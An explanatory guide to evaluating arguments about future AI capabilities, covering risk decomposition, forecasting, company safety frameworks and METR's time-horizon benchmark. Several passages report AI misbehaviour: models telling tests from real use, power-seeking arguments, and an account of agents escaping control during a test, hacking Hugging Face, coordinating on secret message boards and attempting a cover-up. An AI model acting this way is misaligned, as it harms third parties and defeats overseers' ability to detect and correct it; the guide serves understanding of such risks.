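# Will AI Keep Improving? How to Evaluate Arguments That Rest on Future Capabilities

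## What an argument from future capabilities claims

An argument from future capabilities reasons from what AI systems will be able to do at some later date to what people should believe or do now. Much of the debate about AI risk concerns systems that don't exist yet. People who warn that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon, or escape human control, are usually talking about a later generation of models, while people who reply that chatbots still invent facts are talking about the present one. Sceptics also make arguments from future capabilities. The argument that governments can leave AI alone because progress is about to level off depends on a prediction just as much as the argument that they must prepare because AI will soon do most scientific research. Some critics object to any reasoning about unbuilt systems and would judge AI only by the products in use.

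The first step is to write the argument out in full, because speakers seldom do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of these conclusions, the reasoning relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated nearly all their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

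### How developers build, release and test AI models

Today's general-purpose models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides their development into six stages. First, developers collect and clean data. Second, in pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text at this stage, so lower is better. Third, in post-training, developers refine the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They also use this stage to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Fourth,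 engineers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters. ChatGPT is one such system, and GPT-5 is one of the models it has used. Fifth, the company deploys the system, either to customers or only to its own staff. Sixth, it monitors and updates the system. Testing continues throughout, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models.

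"AI" can therefore refer to several different things. A capability is something an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it properly, even if nobody uses it that way. A deployed product is a system that customers or the public can use today. An unreleased model is one that a developer has trained, and may use internally, but has not offered to the public. In 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. A statement that is true of a deployed product can be false of an unreleased model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Test scores add further uncertainty because they often overstate how useful a system is in practice. The *Safety Report* also describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a dangerous capability.

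### Four claims in one sentence

A common warning about AI contains four claims: AI will soon be able to design dangerous viruses, terrorists will use it, a pandemic will follow, and governments must act now.

1. The capability claim is that by some date an AI system will be able to do a certain thing, here to guide an untrained person through the design of a dangerous virus.
2. The use claim is that people will use the system that way or, in arguments about loss of control, that the system itself will act in a certain way.
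3. The harm claim is that serious harm will follow. A design on a screen is not yet a virus, and how far material obstacles still hold back would-be weapon makers remains hard to assess, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
4. The action claim is that somebody should do something about it now.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next. For example, a high score on a biology benchmark is relevant to the capability claim but has little bearing on what terrorists intend.

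The use claim is the easiest to skip in arguments about loss of control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, starts from the hypothesis that capable systems which plan strategically will by default have incentives to gain power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, and that its leading defences, including a set of mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail to establish that version. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will act on it. If these objections hold, this argument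 for catastrophe would lack support even if the capability forecast came true in full. The objections do not affect arguments about human misuse.

Carlsmith uses six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first is a capability claim, that it will become possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, and that can plan and understand what power would do for them. The next three make up the use claim. They are that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive enough to deploy, and that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The last two concern harm. They are that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that this will be an existential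 catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He leaves what to do about it as a further question. Other writers divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for instance, lists as a separate precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The number of premises is partly a matter of taste, as long as each can be true or false by itself.

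### The risk as a product

Write C for the capability arriving by the stated date, U for the harmful use or behaviour, and H for the serious harm. Then

P(C and U and H) = P(C) × P(U | C) × P(H | C and U)

where the upright bar means "given". P(C) is the chance that the capability exists by the date. P(U | C) is the chance that someone uses it harmfully, or that a system behaves harmfully, in a world where the capability exists. P(H | C and U) is the chance that this ends in serious harm even though other people try to prevent it. The action claim has no factor of its own. It takes the product as an input and adds the size of the harm, the cost of acting, and how much acting now would achieve that acting later would not. Carlsmith put rough personal probabilities on his six premises and reached about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

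The equation is a rule of probability and holds whether or not the events are independent, but people can make mistakes when they estimate its terms. P(U | C) is the probability of U in a future world where C is true, with whatever safeguards and temptations that world contains. Someone who pictures today's world is estimating a different probability. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are.

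The number of steps also matters. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%, so an author who is reluctant to write 99% for any step can lower the estimated risk just by splitting the argument into more steps. Merging steps can make the estimate too high, because a single step can hide several things that all have to go wrong. As a check, Carlsmith redid his estimate with three premises instead of six and got nearly the same total, though he concedes that he was by then used to thinking in six.

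A product also covers only one route. The full probability of the harm is

P(H) = P(C and U and H) + P(H without both C and U)

and the second term is easy to forget. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lays out the possible outcomes as a tree that begins with whether transformative AI arrives at all. One of its branches leads to disaster even though the AI has the goals its makers intended: rapid growth causes severe climate change, and the AI resists a change of course. Someone who refutes a single scenario has removed that scenario's share of the risk and no more.

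### Forecasts, conditionals and possibilities

"This will happen" is a forecast. "If this happens, that will follow" is a conditional claim, which a person can hold without any view on whether the first thing will happen. "This could happen" states only a possibility. In the formula, P(C) is a forecast, the other two factors measure the strength of conditional claims, and the product is also a forecast.

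Forecasts, conditional claims and claims of bare possibility call for different evidence. For a forecast, the useful evidence is measured trends, the state of whatever drives them, and base rates, meaning how often predictions or events of that kind have come true before. A conditional claim calls for evidence of a mechanism, which can come from experiments on existing systems that share the relevant feature, comparable cases from other technologies, or theory. The fact that the capability does not exist yet does not refute a conditional claim, but a case where the condition held and the consequence did not follow would count against it. A claim of bare possibility needs only a coherent path that breaks no known constraint, or one laboratory demonstration. Such evidence is easy to supply, but it does not show how likely the outcome is.

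Arguments go wrong when they treat support for one kind of claim as support for another. Sienicki and Sienicki write that extreme AI scenarios deserve examination but "should not be confused with established forecasts". Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they move from "nobody has shown that this will happen" to "this will not happen".

Even when the stakes are very high, a bare possibility may not be enough to support an argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the larger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. The standard objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a big enough imaginary disaster would then justify forbidding almost anything. The paper's answer is that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be so, but this answer depends on a forecast, which needs its own support.

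Sorting claims this way also shows where people disagree. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified the underlying disagreement in each pair. Of these disagreements, 40.1% were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, and 19.0% about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. The percentages are rough, since they come from one podcast's guests and language models did the sorting, but an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months found the same pattern.

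### "AI will plateau" and "this can wait"

Someone who is confident that AI will plateau before reaching the capability is also making a forecast. The chance that the capability does not arrive by the date is 1 − P(C), so they are setting P(C) close to zero and need to give reasons for that. Someone with no opinion about P(C) does not need to give reasons, but cannot be confident that the risk is small.

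Anyone arguing that AI progress will stall would have to give specific reasons, which others could then investigate. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developed four scenarios for AI up to 2030, which the *Safety Report* reproduces. In one of them, progress stalls because larger training runs and stronger reasoning models bring diminishing returns, computing power or another input runs short, investment drops sharply, or no major new algorithm is found. A historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons.

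*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists the ways humanity might survive AI, including a technical plateau, and puts the burden on sceptics to explain which one they expect and why. As evidence against a plateau, it cites the recent pace of improvement and the talent and money behind it. Asking this of sceptics corrects an imbalance, since critics often treat only the stories of disaster as speculative. But it can go too far, because raising a difficulty for each survival story does not show that each is improbable.

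Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* is more even-handed. It treats the burden of proof as a starting probability that evidence then changes. The claim "My startup will be the next Google" starts with a low probability because very few startups become that successful. For AI, the starting probability depends on the comparison chosen, and people on either side of the debate have to defend their choice. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden transformation look unlikely. But people have been trying to build general AI only since about 1956, so a few decades of failure are weak evidence that the task takes centuries.

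Someone who says "this can wait" is forecasting both that the harm will not come before a certain time and that preparations, once begun, will take less time than remains. Lead time is how long a safeguard, law or institution takes to prepare before it works. If a safeguard has a lead time of five years and the capability is four years off, it is already too late to have the safeguard ready in time, even if nothing looks wrong yet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes doing nothing as one option among others, and choosing it means relying on at least a rough estimate of the odds. Someone who says "act now" is also making a forecast, that early measures will help, and those measures can turn out useless or harmful.

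### Making a claim checkable

"AGI soon" is too vague for any event to prove it wrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but people draw the line in different places, and "soon" can mean two years or twenty. "AI has hit a wall" has the same problem. Either claim can be tested once the speaker specifies the task, the success rate, the date and who decides whether it came true.

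| Claim | Task | Success rate | Date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI soon" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody |
| More than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 | Automating the human work that speeds up science and technology | Not stated | 2036 | Nobody named |
| A 50% chance of reaching a set score in mathematics | Undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath benchmark | 55%, then 75% | 2027, then 2030 | Nobody named |
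| An invented example: month-long software projects | 100 unpublished projects, each a month's work for a skilled engineer, with no human help | 80% | 31 December 2028 | A named outside evaluator |

Karnofsky made the transformative-AI claim in 2021, and the mathematics forecast comes from experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study, as the *Safety Report* summarises it. Even the mathematics forecast is open to dispute, because "by 2027" could mean the first or the last day of the year, and two laboratories could get different scores on the same problems by using different tools.

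People who make these claims should specify whether an unreleased model counts, and should specify the success rate more carefully than they usually do. Researchers often measure progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The same model has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%, and even 80% is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions. A sceptic could make "AI has hit a wall" checkable by predicting that no model will pass the month-long software test above before 2031. Forecasters on either side should attach a probability, though one outcome can seldom refute a 70% forecast, and judging the probabilities takes a record of many forecasts.

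A precise claim is easier to check but can miss what matters. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too loose for a prediction market, and adds that overly precise versions can exclude scenarios that ought to count. A model can score 90% on a programming benchmark and still be unable to build working software. The checkable claim is often a proxy for what people care about, and the argument then also needs support for the conditional claim that links the two.

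## Whether to judge AI only by the products in use

One way to avoid the trouble with forecasts is to judge AI only by the systems people already use. A government that did this would act on wrongful arrests, copied artwork and biased software, and would leave aside what a later model might do. The idea's best-known defenders wrote a 2021 paper nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots", which portrayed language models as programs that string likely words together without understanding them.

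In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors objected in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and listed harms it had left out: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the growing power of a few companies. Margaret Mitchell, another author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

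### The case for products only

Harm from a product leaves evidence. The 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna of DAIR and the linguist Emily Bender, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. Victims of these harms can testify, courts can question the companies involved, and regulators can check whether a new rule reduced the harm.

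Claims about future systems are much harder to refute. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out that the probability of human-level AI by some date comes from polling experts, so it is a personal judgement, unlike the frequency of heads in repeated coin tosses. The problem gets worse when someone multiplies that probability by a huge number. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a 1% chance of it counts as 10 billion lives, more than everyone now alive. A 0.01% chance counts as 100 million. No observation settles which probability is right, and either one produces a total that outweighs almost any present harm.

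Attention is also limited. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argues that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't study every danger at once. It notes that asteroids could end civilisation too, yet societies spend little on deflecting them because a strike is unlikely and other problems are pressing. Measures against distant risks can also hinder measures against present ones. Restricting the open release of models, for example, may make sense to someone worried about superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), but it can protect monopolies and make models harder to inspect.

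Finally, AI companies gain from talk of powerful AI. Müller and Spielkamp observe that companies lose nothing by warning about superintelligence, because either the technology stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. Bender and Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", have kept to this argument as the models have changed. According to KQED's summary, Hanna and Bender's 2025 book *The AI Con* treats enthusiasts and prophets of doom as two sides of the same coin. In a November 2026 interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender said that both groups present AI as inevitable and imminent, which encourages people to buy it as soon as possible. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), from the same month, the journalist Gil Duran asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and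 power, a suspicion he discusses with Gebru.

Most of these writers don't go as far as judging AI only by the products in use. Richards and colleagues say that people can and should forecast AI in the near term, and they want some research on extinction to continue. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to letting remote forecasts set the priorities. Hanna and Bender, like DAIR, come closer to a strict rule because they treat the later dangers as fantasy.

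### How Cohere wrote the standard into policy

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, adopted a version of this position as company policy. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how each company will handle severe risks. These frameworks usually name a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra tests or safeguards, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, calls for identifying dangerous capability levels in advance and checking for them throughout a model's life.

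In its framework, Cohere (2025) limits its assurance work, the tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It notes that other companies' frameworks address risks such as weapons, self-replication and autonomous research. Cohere justifies its choice by arguing that studies of these dangers often lack a clear account of how harm would come about. Research on biological weapons, for instance, had looked at access to information but not at the remaining steps to an attack, and hadn't systematically compared language models with an ordinary internet search.

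That was a fair complaint about the research, but better research can address it. Amazon's framework relies on uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as internet search.

Before releasing a new model, Cohere requires that it show "no significant regressions" from the models it has already launched. This protects customers from a product that gets worse, but it is a weak test for new dangers, because a model can gain a harmful ability without regressing on anything in the test set. Small declines can also add up. If each version scored 2% lower on safety than the last, and nobody considered that drop significant, the tenth new version would score about 18% lower than the original.

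Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, the median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. The assessors objected that declining even to monitor a risk requires great confidence, and that Cohere hadn't said what would change its mind.

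The 8% is an imperfect measure of the products-only standard. Cohere also lost marks for having no board risk committee or audit function, which has nothing to do with forecasting. Many of the criteria assess how a company prepares for capabilities that haven't appeared, so a company that rejects that aim was bound to score badly. Cohere did well on one criterion, scoring 75% for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. Its failure to set a trigger is the more serious fault, because it could have kept its focus on present risks and still named the test result that would make it reconsider.

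### What the rule misses

The main argument against waiting for products to cause harm is that safeguards take time to develop. Aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI can become safe the same way, because some possible harms are global or irreversible and capabilities may improve before safeguards exist. Governments therefore have to choose between acting on thin evidence and acting too late, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma".

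Products also change faster than rules do. Naver, a South Korean company, has committed to evaluating its models every three months, or whenever performance has grown sixfold. If a law takes three years to draft, pass and enforce, and a new model appears every six months, the law will first apply to the sixth model after the one its drafters studied. Rapid change has also weakened Hanna and Bender's own essay, which in 2023 compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys, and denied that the models could reason. Two years later, the OpenAI model achieved its gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. People can still argue about whether to call that reasoning, but the comparison with a toy was a bad guide to what the next models would do.

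Judging AI only by the products on sale also leaves out unreleased models and systems under test. In late July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, outside researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had used secret message boards they had built to coordinate the attack and then attempts at a cover-up. A strict products-only rule would exclude this evidence because no customer was using the agents, even though the attack was observed and had a real victim. The argument from observable harm therefore supports a broader rule than its defenders draw from it, one that counts tests and laboratory accidents as well as products.

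Ignoring projections also means betting that the next systems will resemble the present ones closely enough for the same precautions to work. Defenders of the rule can reply that DAIR's demand that companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output doesn't depend on a forecast, because it would apply to any future model. But the objection still holds for safeguards aimed at a particular ability, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA in case AI helps someone design a virus.

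None of this shows that any particular projection is right. Lead times alone would justify preparing for any danger someone can imagine, so the case for preparing also needs separate evidence that the danger is coming. A safeguard built too early may suit a kind of system that nobody ends up building. Products change so fast that this year's model is a poor guide to the model of three years from now, but that speed doesn't show how much better the later one will be or at what. Sceptics' mistakes about language models in 2023 don't make a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 correct. Richards and colleagues are also right that uncertainty grows the further ahead a projection looks, so one for next year deserves more trust than one for 2040.

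### Does talk of future AI distract people or sell products?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by raising investment, letting executives dominate policy debates, and turning companies' and politicians' attention to the future. They find little support for the steps in this argument. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction was rising.

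This evidence weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter. More importantly, steady attention to present harms doesn't show how much attention they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. But even proof that talk of extinction distracts from present harms would affect only the action claim, which is about what to do first. It wouldn't show that the capability won't arrive.

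Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was more careful than most critics of the 2023 letter. He called its worries valid in the long term but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms (quoted in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong*). In November 2026 he, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

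A company's financial interest is a good reason not to take its word, but it isn't evidence that the company is wrong, and such interests can favor either side of this debate. Tobacco and energy firms usually played down the risks of their products, as Swoboda and colleagues note, and a firm that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation. AI companies can also gain when people judge AI only by the products in use. Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, urged people to concentrate on current problems, and Cohere sells to banks and public agencies, which want reassurance about the risks they know.

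The marketing explanation fits some of the people giving warnings better than others. In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists accepted such claims because they came from insiders. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is as scornful of insiders' percentage estimates of extinction risk, which it regards as guesses because nobody has a method for calculating them. But it also warns that critics who already distrust the industry are too quick to say "they're just trying to scare us."

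The best way to test a suspicion of hype is with evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word, such as outside investigation. In the Hugging Face case, later disclosures showed a much larger attack than anyone had suspected from OpenAI's first report. If OpenAI had been exaggerating its models' power to sell them, the attack should have turned out to be smaller than first reported, though one case proves little about the industry.

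### Which claims about future AI can be tested early

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Mitchell complained to Reuters that the 2023 letter never made clear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". Hanna and Bender complained that nobody could check whether GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because OpenAI wouldn't disclose the data. Both complaints were right, but the letter could have named a test, and outsiders can test a model on problems written after its training ended, such as new ones from the annual Mathematical Olympiad.

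A claim about 2035 is harder to test, because it can't be shown to be wrong before then unless it also implies something about the years in between. It is useful to ask a forecaster what should be visible by next year if the forecast is on course. Several of the signs below come from company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues quote, and the one about human labour comes from Richards and colleagues.

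| Claim about future AI | Early sign | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will break into well-defended company networks without human help | Models reliably solve hard hacking exercises at a professional's level | Several new models bring no improvement on fresh exercises |
| AI will help an untrained person make a biological weapon | In harmless practice tasks, novices with a model outperform novices with internet search | Well-run trials of the newest models find no difference |
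| AI will greatly speed up AI research | A generation's improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The pace stays the same while AI does more of the work |
| AI will stop depending on human labour | Mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping run without people | These industries still need large workforces |
| AI will hide its aims until nobody can stop it | Weaker systems try to hide things and people catch them | Almost nothing, if successful hiding is part of the claim |

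Companies often fail to make their own signs precise enough. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" left undefined. Even a precise threshold fails as a test if the company can drop it once a model passes it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific thresholds in a draft and removed them from the final version. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft thresholds on hacking tests.

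Richards and colleagues call the steps toward a catastrophe "checkpoints" and think people would have time to step in at each one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once argued more simply that people would notice a hostile AI and turn off the computers. He has since voiced concern about existential risk himself, mainly from misuse. The Hugging Face incident somewhat weakens the case that people would notice and step in in time, since the agents tried to cover their tracks and the scale of the attack emerged only about a month after OpenAI's first report. But people did catch the agents, which is evidence against the view that nobody would notice.

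Swoboda and colleagues argue that checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed, because it could outplan and persuade the people meant to stop it. This conclusion largely follows from how they define superintelligence, so no test of an existing system could refute it. But researchers can test whether developers are getting closer to building one.

Some claims can't be tested early, such as the claim that AI ability will jump suddenly without warning signs, or that a system will hide perfectly. Nor can anyone check a 10% chance of extinction against the outcome, because extinction would happen once or never. Even a sign that does appear can be hard to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, but there is no scale for measuring that distance. Untestable claims can still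 be true, but they are no basis for a date or a precise probability. Sceptics make them too. "Language models don't really understand anything" rules out no future performance unless the speaker names a task that a system without understanding could never do.

### When current products are the right evidence

The choice of evidence depends on how long a decision has to hold. Let L be the decision's lead time, S the time it will then stay in force before anyone can revise it, and G the time until AI changes enough to alter the answer. If

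L + S < G

then the products in use, properly tested, are the right evidence. If L + S is larger than G, the decision also needs evidence about later systems: tests of models not yet on sale, measured trends, and the early signs described above. G is itself an estimate, and it differs from question to question.

A court judging a wrongful arrest should look only at the software the police used, since no later model can change what happened. A school choosing a tutoring program for next term can test the programs on offer. If it can cancel after four months, a better model in a year doesn't matter. A ministry planning a law that will take two years to pass and stay unrevised for five has to consider what AI might do over the next seven years. Cohere can decide whether to sell a finished model mostly by testing that model, but it can't use the same tests to decide which safeguards to start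 building for the model after next.

Today's products still matter to longer-term decisions. If a product can already do the disputed task, that settles whether AI is capable of it. If it can't, the failure counts against a forecast only if there is reason to expect the obstacle to last through the forecast period. For example, a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes may be gone in the next release, but AI's dependence on power plants and chip factories is likely to change slowly because those take years to build.

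## Establishing what AI can do now

People on both sides of the debate often start from a wrong idea of what AI can do today, and they will carry that error into any forecast they make. A sceptic tries a free chatbot, watches it botch a simple request, and concludes that AI can't reason, but has only tested a weak system. Someone alarmed by AI reads that a strong model can do 12-hour tasks and misreads the test result to mean that it could replace a programmer for a day and a half.

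### Four systems that people call "AI"

"What AI can do now" can refer to a free product, the best model anyone can pay to use, that model set up with the right tools, or an unreleased model.

Recent progress is least visible in free products. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration*, from December 2025, compares two models tested by METR, a non-profit research group. At the end of 2024, the best model, o1, had a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take people 41 minutes. A year later, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same chance with tasks that take people 2 hours 53 minutes. Yet OpenAI was reportedly finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, who asks things like which film to watch. Most of the gains were in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers use.

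The best public models don't always impress people either. OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month in November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported mostly negative reactions in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he found that Anthropic's strongest public model was no better than its cheaper model for most household uses. The difference appears on long or difficult tasks, so someone who tests both models only with everyday questions will miss it.

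A model can do more when other software, called a scaffold or harness, lets it run code, open files and try again after a mistake. When METR moved its tests to a new system, o3's score on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and a task-by-task comparison suggested that the drop wasn't due to chance.

Finally, developers hold some models back. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to them so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The public did not get a model of that class until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent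 some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also restricted its initial release of GPT-5.6 that month because, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners.

Other models stay inside the company for longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR learned of them during a study inside the company. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only if you count such models.

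Which AI systems to test depends on the question. If the question is whether a novice criminal could use AI for something this week, the relevant systems are those the criminal can buy or download. Unreleased models also matter if the question is whether anyone has built an AI that can do it. Outsiders can rarely test those models, so a careful sceptic should say "no public model can do this" and leave open whether an unreleased one can.

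### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI models can do. It rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228, ranging from about a second of human work to about 30 hours. Each is self-contained, and a computer can mark the result. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.
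2. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If nobody has tried a task or finished it, a researcher usually estimates the length.
3. The model tries each task several times, usually six to eight, with tools. Each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for cheating and count it as failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that shows the model's chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
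5. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success. For each model, METR picks the values of h and β that best match its passes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

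80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour 10 minutes. On the same curve, it has a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a thirty-hour one.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance at every 12-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to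 the project, as a freelancer might be, and someone who already knows the code could be much quicker.

### Why the test can't measure the best models

METR's 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and others that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show the limit of its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which METR researcher Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to eight or twenty.

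This is a form of saturation, the point at which models score so high that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. On an ordinary benchmark, scores bunch near the top. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a better model has almost no room to score higher. METR's measure has no maximum score, so when it saturates, the interval gets wider instead.

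METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the task set "nearly saturated". An early version of Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That interval overlaps almost entirely with the one for Opus 4.6, so the test couldn't show which model was better. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval is still informative, since 8.5 hours is a full working day.

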